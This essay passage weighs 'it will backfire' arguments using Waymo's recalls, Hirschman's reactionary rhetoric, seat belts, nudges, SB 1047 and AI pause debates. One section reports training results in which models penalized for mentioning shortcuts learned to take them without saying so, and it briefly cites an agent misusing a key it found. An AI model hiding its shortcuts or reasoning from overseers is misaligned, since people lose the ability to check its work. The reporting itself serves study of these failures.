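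In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, but seven drivers employed by one company would be unlikely to do so on the same day.

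These failures resemble the accidents with deleted files because the possible harm was familiar but the way it could happen was strange. They also show a gap in Waymo's crash comparison, which covers only surface streets. A low injury rate there is not evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.

### One fault and one correction for every car

The school bus fault affected 3,067 cars, whereas a person's bad driving habit doesn't spread to 3,000 other drivers overnight. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week. The repair was finished eight weeks after the first known incident, so the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between the two.

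But Waymo installed the new software in every affected car in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. Airlines also correct a fault across a whole fleet, but mechanics often have to work on each aircraft.

Sometimes a company can act before it has found a repair. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 of its cars could drive if flooding was likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This crude correction didn't require anyone to know exactly why the software had made the mistake.

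A correction that reaches every car may still be incomplete. NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was finished. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

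The freeway repair also fell short. Waymo finished updating its cars in June, but they entered closed lanes eleven more times between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned them from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Its latest recall covers 4,488 cars. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) says the company reported no collisions or injuries from these events but was still working on a remedy.

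The number of cars that share a fault is also growing. A May 2025 Waymo recall for software that could let a car hit a roadway barrier covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*. The same fault across Waymo's whole fleet today would affect almost four times as many.

### Would more driverless miles mean more injuries?

A lower risk per mile could still mean more injuries in total if driverless taxis led to far more driving. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so the total would rise only if its cars drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced. Waymo says overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, but that figure is too low if each trip replaces one by a human driver.

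Not every Waymo mile replaces a mile of human driving, however, because some trips replace a bus ride or a walk, and taxis also drive empty between customers. Even if only half did, the total number of injury crashes would still fall, because Waymo has 0.67 per million miles and people would have had about 1.9 in the half million miles replaced.

### Why other AI systems may not do as well

Waymo's cars do a narrow job in places and conditions that the company has approved. Freeways were a modest extension of that job, but the cars had enough trouble there for California to ban them. An agent with access to a company's email, files and payments can face a much wider range of situations.

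Waymo spent about a decade testing with people ready to take the wheel. It still introduces its cars in stages, starting on closed courses (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By contrast, an AI supplier can release an agent without anyone supervising its first million tasks.

Crashes are hard to hide, and the law requires companies to report them. Even the school bus violations were fairly easy to detect, because many buses carry cameras that record passing cars. If a hospital's AI agent postponed a cancer checkup, that would be harder to detect, since no camera would record it.

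A self-driving car can usually stop when it can't handle a situation, but the two San Francisco accidents show that deciding when to stop takes judgment. The Cruise car should have stayed still, and the Waymo cars should have moved. An AI agent that runs a power grid may have no comparable safe option, because doing nothing could also cause a blackout.

Finally, Waymo owns all its cars, so it can change or restrict every one of them. But a company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't make people install a corrected version.

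## When is "it will backfire" a reason, and when is it a reflex?

Driverless cars make strange new mistakes, but Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Someone who warned in 2015 that driverless cars would backfire would have been right about the mistakes but wrong about the total harm. People raise the same objection to almost any attempt to improve things, including attempts to use AI, regulate it or slow it down. They are sometimes right, so it helps to distinguish a warning about a particular plan from a habit of expecting the worst.

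In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) described three arguments that have been used against reform repeatedly over two centuries. Critics claim that a reform will make the problem worse (perversity), change nothing important (futility), or endanger something valuable that people already have, even if it works (jeopardy). Hirschman expanded this analysis in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

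### From the French Revolution to the workhouse

In 1790, the British politician Edmund Burke made an argument from perversity when he predicted that the French Revolution, which promised liberty and equality, would end in massacres and the rule of an "ignoble oligarchy". He was largely correct. Within four years the revolutionary government had executed thousands of people, and within ten years the general Napoleon had seized power.

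Burke's forecast was about one country, and events could have proved it wrong. After Napoleon's fall, the German writer Adam Müller turned it into a general law. He declared that the French Revolution proved people who act without religion cannot break any chains without sinking into deeper slavery. This law covered every future attempt at liberation, whatever its details.

The French Revolution also inspired a classic argument from futility. *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, a 2022 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points to the historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought the Revolution had changed France much less than people believed. Many of its supposed achievements, such as centralized government, had begun under the kings.

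As an example of jeopardy, Sunstein quotes the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who wrote in 1895 that if the masses had held political power when mechanical looms and railways were invented, these inventions would have been impossible or would have come only through revolutions and massacres. He thought it lucky that democracy had come later. In the next century, aircraft and antibiotics spread quickly in countries where most adults could vote, which counts against his theory.

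The three arguments conflict. A revolution that turned France into a tyranny can't also have left it much the same, and Hirschman notes that different critics usually make the two claims. Someone who argues jeopardy usually accepts that the reform would achieve its aim, while people who make either of the other arguments deny it. A critic who is unsure can combine all three, for instance by giving a plan a 70% chance of doing nothing, 20% of doing harm and 10% of working. But a critic who asserts all three with confidence probably dislikes the plan for some other reason.

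Acting on a warning about perversity can also do harm. By the early 1800s, critics of England's Poor Laws were arguing that aid encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. Parliament agreed and in 1834 made workhouses the main source of help. Officials separated families there and made people wear special clothing, so that only the desperate would apply. The workhouses led to riots and to Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, and Hirschman says they discredited the critics' argument for a long time.

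Hirschman thought perverse effects were real but much rarer than critics claimed. Side effects usually cancel only part of a policy's benefit. Some kinds of aid create little temptation to qualify on purpose, since hardly anyone would blind themselves to collect a disability payment. And because governments make policy repeatedly, they can notice mistakes and correct them.

These are good reasons, but Hirschman did not count how often reforms backfire. He showed that the argument is common, which doesn't make it wrong. He had closely checked one case, a 1936 Colombian land law meant to turn tenants into owners. Nearly everyone in Colombia said it had led landlords to evict their tenants. Hirschman went through the records and found that the law had done a good deal of good.

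### What reformers say in reply

Hirschman found that reformers have bad habits of their own. They assume that new reforms will always strengthen older ones, warn that disaster will follow unless people act at once, and claim that history is on their side, so resistance is pointless. *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction*, a blog post, quotes the imaginary exchanges in which he paired each habit with the opposing reactionary argument. In one, a progressive answers a reactionary's warning that acting will be disastrous by predicting disaster from inaction.

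Such warnings can also be correct. A review in the magazine Chronicles gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and died in exile on Taiwan.

These habits turn up in discussions of AI, though not always among people who want reform. Those who say that AI will arrive whatever anyone does are claiming that history is on their side. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, long hoped that safety and commercial success would support each other in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still describes this hope but says he has become convinced that companies also need to slow down.

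### How "unintended" came to mean "obvious"

Critics of reform now usually talk about "unintended consequences" instead of perversity. *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) traces this shift. Merton, who made the subject famous, included good surprises as well as bad ones. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the phrase for useful things nobody planned, such as how market prices coordinate millions of buyers and sellers. In the 1960s and 1970s, American writers disappointed by government poverty programs began using similar language for policies that failed.

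Faust gives much of the credit for the modern meaning of "unintended consequences" to *Losing Ground*, the political scientist Charles Murray's 1984 attack on welfare. Murray proposed a "law of unintended rewards", which says that any payment to people in a bad situation makes the situation more attractive. A conservative think tank promoted the book heavily, sending out more than 700 free copies. The phrase appeared fewer than 100 times per two-year Congress up to the 1990s, but more than 1,000 times in each of the two Congresses from 2007 to 2010.

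She finds it odd that politicians call consequences "unintended" when they consider them entirely predictable. In 2014, for example, a senator opposed a higher minimum wage because its unintended consequences were "obviously" fewer entry-level jobs. But lawmakers may not intend a harm that their critics expect, so it is more useful to ask whether the critics' prediction is right.

Faust says the value of "it will backfire" depends on evidence about the particular policy. Her history is weaker evidence of who abuses the phrase. She thinks conservatives and business groups used it most consistently, but both parties used it and she doesn't count how often each did. She also describes left-wing scholars making much the same argument in other words, for example that court victories for civil rights left many Black Americans worse off by creating a false appearance of progress. Shorten, in *Reactionary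 rhetoric reconsidered*, likewise argues that reactionary thinking is not the same as the political right in general.

### Do seat belts make people drive worse?

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman used data to test the argument that car safety rules backfire because people who feel safer may drive faster or less carefully. The US government had begun requiring seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars in the 1960s, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving had cancelled almost the whole benefit, with fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. Sunstein notes that this was a finding of futility, because total deaths had not risen.

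Other researchers repeatedly challenged the result. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav published an analysis of how many people actually wore seat belts in each US state. They found that greater use reduced total road deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. The safety measure had not backfired, but its benefit was smaller than the government had estimated.

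A rough calculation shows how much worse people would have to drive for seat belts to backfire. The US road safety regulator estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car passenger's risk of death by about 45%. Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year, 80 of them inside cars, and everyone in a car starts wearing a belt. The belts don't protect people outside cars, so nothing offsets the harm to them from any extra crashes.

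| Rise in crashes | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 20 | 64 |
| 10% | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| 56% | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| 80% | 79 | 36 | 115 |

Belted drivers could take more risks, as Peltzman argued, and kill more pedestrians without coming close to cancelling the benefit of the belts. Crashes would have to rise by 56% before the belts stopped saving lives overall. Whether belts backfire therefore depends on how much drivers compensate, not just on whether they do.

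Drivers may compensate more for other safety equipment than for seat belts. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers took more risks. Drivers can feel better brakes working every day, but they notice a seat belt's protection only in a crash.

This kind of backfire could be a bigger problem with AI agents. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a month and its users catch 90% of them, so ten do harm. The supplier then halves the mistakes to 50. If users relax and catch only 80%, ten will still do harm, and if they catch 70%, 15 will, which is more than before the improvement. The engineer at Mergify who stopped reading an agent's requests had relaxed in this way. A company could find out how common this is by occasionally inserting a harmless mistake and recording whether anyone notices.

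### A good objection helps to repair the plan

Sunstein thinks people should use tests to settle whether a policy will backfire ("perversity") or have no effect ("futility"). He has a stake in the outcome because he is best known for promoting "nudges", such as reminders and default options, which steer people without forcing them. But he accepts that some nudges backfire.

One of his examples is automatic enrollment in retirement plans. Employers introduced it because many workers never got around to signing up. The law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued that it could reduce total saving, because employers often set the default contribution at only 3% of pay and workers tend to leave it there.

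Suppose that 60 of 100 equally paid workers would sign up on their own and save 8% of their pay, an average of 4.8% across all 100. With automatic enrollment, 90 take part, but only 30 choose 8% and the other 60 stay at the default of 3%. Participation rises by half, while average saving falls to 4.2%. Bubb and Pildes identified the cause, the low default, so an employer can address it. Raising the default to 6% would bring average saving to 6% if workers behaved the same way. Bubb and Pildes would prefer to make saving compulsory, which would also address the cause.

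Sunstein also warns that critics often call a policy futile when they mean the problem is huge. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, so a campaign that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would barely change the total. But if each life saved is worth $10 million, as he assumes, the campaign's benefit would be $10 billion. The case for a measure depends on how its benefit compares with its cost, however large the remaining problem is.

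Trials can measure such effects fairly. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 trials that two American "nudge units" had run, including the disappointing ones. The nudges did work, raising the share of people who did what the organizers wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but that was much less than the average of 8.7 points in studies from academic journals.

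### Against letting AI act, and against regulating it

The general argument that a well-meaning machine will do harm because well-meaning people have done harm resembles Müller's law. It would be an equally strong reason to stop doctors and engineers from acting, or hospital clerks from booking appointments.

A critic who points to the PocketOS accident is more useful, because a company can take precautions against an agent that finds a key and misuses it.

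Critics of AI regulation used all three of Hirschman's arguments against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Newsom warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, which is a perversity argument. Others feared it would hurt startups and developers who publish their models freely, which is a jeopardy argument.

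The most precise objection was that the bill would be futile. It covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Developers could therefore have trained ever more powerful models without reaching the cost threshold. Like the objection to the 3% default, this one pointed to a remedy. An earlier draft had covered any model that performed as well as those above the computing threshold, but lawmakers removed the clause under political pressure.

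Other objections to AI laws are less specific. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from AEI, an American think tank that favors free markets, compares AI laws to the old laws that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every car. It argues that the red flag laws delayed the benefits of faster travel and discouraged the public from learning how to behave around cars. Both effects are plausible, but the post doesn't estimate either one or give evidence that pedestrians became less careful.

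Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a fuller case against laws aimed at particular technologies. He argues that large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, that lawmakers can't gather the knowledge they need because it is scattered among millions of people, and that rules change so slowly that they soon become obsolete. Bluesky, a small social network, stopped operating in Mississippi when one such law required sites to verify users' ages.

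He is less convincing on how much harm such laws do. He asks whether the good done by laws against deceptive AI-generated political ads outweighs the harm of discouraging parody, and answers, "No one knows." If so, no one knows that the harm is greater either. But in a study he cites, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. That is substantial harm, though the estimate leaves out the value of the privacy people gained.

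Dickinson would rely mainly on general laws, such as the right to sue someone who has caused harm. Lawsuits work best when a victim can trace the harm to one culprit. They would have done little about the ozone hole, since nobody could have shown whose refrigerator caused a particular case of skin cancer. He also writes that centrally made rules will "necessarily misfire", which would have to include the rules for certifying aircraft and testing drugs. Those rules have drawbacks, but flying became much safer under them, and drug trials catch many dangerous drugs.

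His point about slow-changing rules is the most important, because it challenges Hirschman's hope that governments will correct their mistakes. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser side with Hirschman. They argue that waiting is itself a decision and that lawmakers can revise a bad rule. But they admit that rules tend to persist even when evidence suggests they should change.

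The history of steamboats supports both sides. After a series of boiler explosions, Congress passed a vague safety law in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, but it did not create a national inspection service until 1871. That system lasted, but before it existed, the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed an estimated 1,700 people or more.

### Against slowing it down

The debate over slowing AI concerns deliberate harm and misuse as well as accidents, but the arguments have the same structure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible is a form of the futility argument. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which is a perversity argument if the pause was meant to make the world safer. His fear that people would lose the benefits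 of AI is a jeopardy argument. These claims are compatible if he means that a worldwide pause won't happen and that a pause by only some countries would do harm.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refuses and races ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. This answers Amodei's objection because Lifland says what he would do if the feared reaction occurred. It is still uncertain whether the plan would work, since China might agree to a slowdown and then cheat.

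Even some supporters of slowing AI development worry that it could backfire. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. One supporter warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

Others use the argument from futility to demand more caution. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop. The comparison holds only if a cliff is near and stopping does no harm, and both points are in dispute.

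### Putting numbers on a backfire

Google measured a backfire in its own AI training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

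Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the penalty look like a success. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when they penalized a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without saying so. They had named the mechanism, and Google has now measured the effect in its own training. The result concerns penalties on written reasoning, so developers can use it without giving up other penalties. But one accidental run doesn't show how large the effect would be in other models.

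Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the delay may be largely futile. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime and its competitors don't have to wait.

This figure comes from a model of how AI develops, and nobody can rerun 2026 without the delay to check it, so it is less certain than Google's. But other forecasters can dispute the model's assumptions, which they couldn't do if the group had just called the delay pointless. And if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities, it probably barely postpones new cures too, so a critic would need a special reason to call it both useless and very harmful.

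### Four questions to ask

The examples suggest four questions for anyone who hears that a plan will backfire:

1. Does the critic name a mechanism, a series of steps from the plan to the harm?
2. Does the critic estimate how large the effect will be?
3. Does the critic judge doing nothing by the same standard?
4. Would the argument forbid almost any plan?

| Argument | Names a mechanism | Estimates the size | Judges inaction equally | Forbids almost everything |
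|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts make people drive carelessly | Yes | Yes, but later data disagree | Yes | No |
| Penalizing a model's written reasoning hides its shortcuts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047's threshold would soon miss powerful models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Technology-specific laws misfire (Dickinson) | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Most such laws |
| AI will do harm because well-meaning people have | No | No | No | Yes |

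An argument can do well on all four questions and still be wrong, as Peltzman's probably was, but other people can find the error. Nobody would know in advance when to believe a vague argument, even though it can turn out to be right.

Critics most often neglect what happens if nobody acts. SB 1047 might have missed many powerful models by 2029, but without the bill, its requirements covered no models. The objection would be decisive only if a false sense of security, or some other harm from the bill, outweighed its benefits. People arguing against the use of an AI agent make the same omission when they count the patients it might harm but not those whom overworked clerks already harm. In his book, Hirschman recommends assessing the dangers of both action and inaction, and remembering that the worst does not always happen.

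### The reversal test

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect a bias toward leaving things as they are. If someone thinks raising some quantity would do harm, they should also consider whether lowering it would do good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the current amount happens to be about the best possible. If they can't, they may simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Many people object to enhancing it, but almost nobody wants to reduce it.

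Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent handles 20% of bookings. The managers reject raising this to 40% because it might backfire, but they also reject cutting it to 10%. They could have a good reason, such as staff having time to check 20% and no more. "We have always done it this way" would be a bad reason, especially if somebody chose the figure arbitrarily.

The test also applies to the speed of AI progress, which results from competition, investors' money and the supply of chips, not from the choice of any one person or government. Anyone who thinks slowing down would be a disaster should say whether going faster would be better. If it wouldn't be, they need a reason to think these forces have produced the right speed. Amodei and Lifland both think progress is now too fast, so neither is defending the status quo.

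Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Changing course can be expensive, and people know more about the current situation than about any alternative. Under the test, people only have to explain why they prefer the current situation, so the result doesn't show whether more or less would be better.

### When the harm can't be undone

The best defense of caution applies to permanent mistakes. Hirschman expected governments to notice their mistakes and correct them, but they can't correct a permanent one. The burden should therefore be on those who want to risk permanent harm to show that their plan is safe, not on objectors to prove that it is dangerous.

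A simple example with invented figures supports this. Suppose a company can release an AI system now or test it for a year first. The system has a 90% chance of being sound, and a sound system is worth $100 million if released now or $90 million if released after testing. It has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, which the tests would find. If the company releases a flawed system without testing it, the flaw costs $800 million if the harm can't be undone, or $20 million to fix if it can.

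| | Harm can't be undone | Harm can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $10 million | $88 million |
| Test for a year first | $81 million | $81 million |

In the left column, releasing now looks worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth eight times as much because the company can still release the system later. In the right column, the company should release now. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the general argument in 1974, using the development of wild land as their example. The argument doesn't depend on any special fear of new things.

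The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the tests had only a 1 in 10 chance of finding the flaw, waiting would be worth $9 million, slightly less than releasing at once. Someone who wants to pause AI should therefore say what people would learn during the pause and how long it would take. Lifland, for example, doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he wants a slowdown of many years.

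Waiting can do permanent harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a strict rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid everything, including the rule itself, because precautions also carry risks. A burden of proof avoids this problem only if it grows with the size of the permanent harm and applies to delay as well as action. For example, an agent that books routine appointments should need much less evidence than one that controls a power grid.

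Often the easiest precaution is to make an action reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions. A customer then needs less proof that an agent is reliable. Some decisions can't be reversed. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back, so it should have stronger evidence of safety first.
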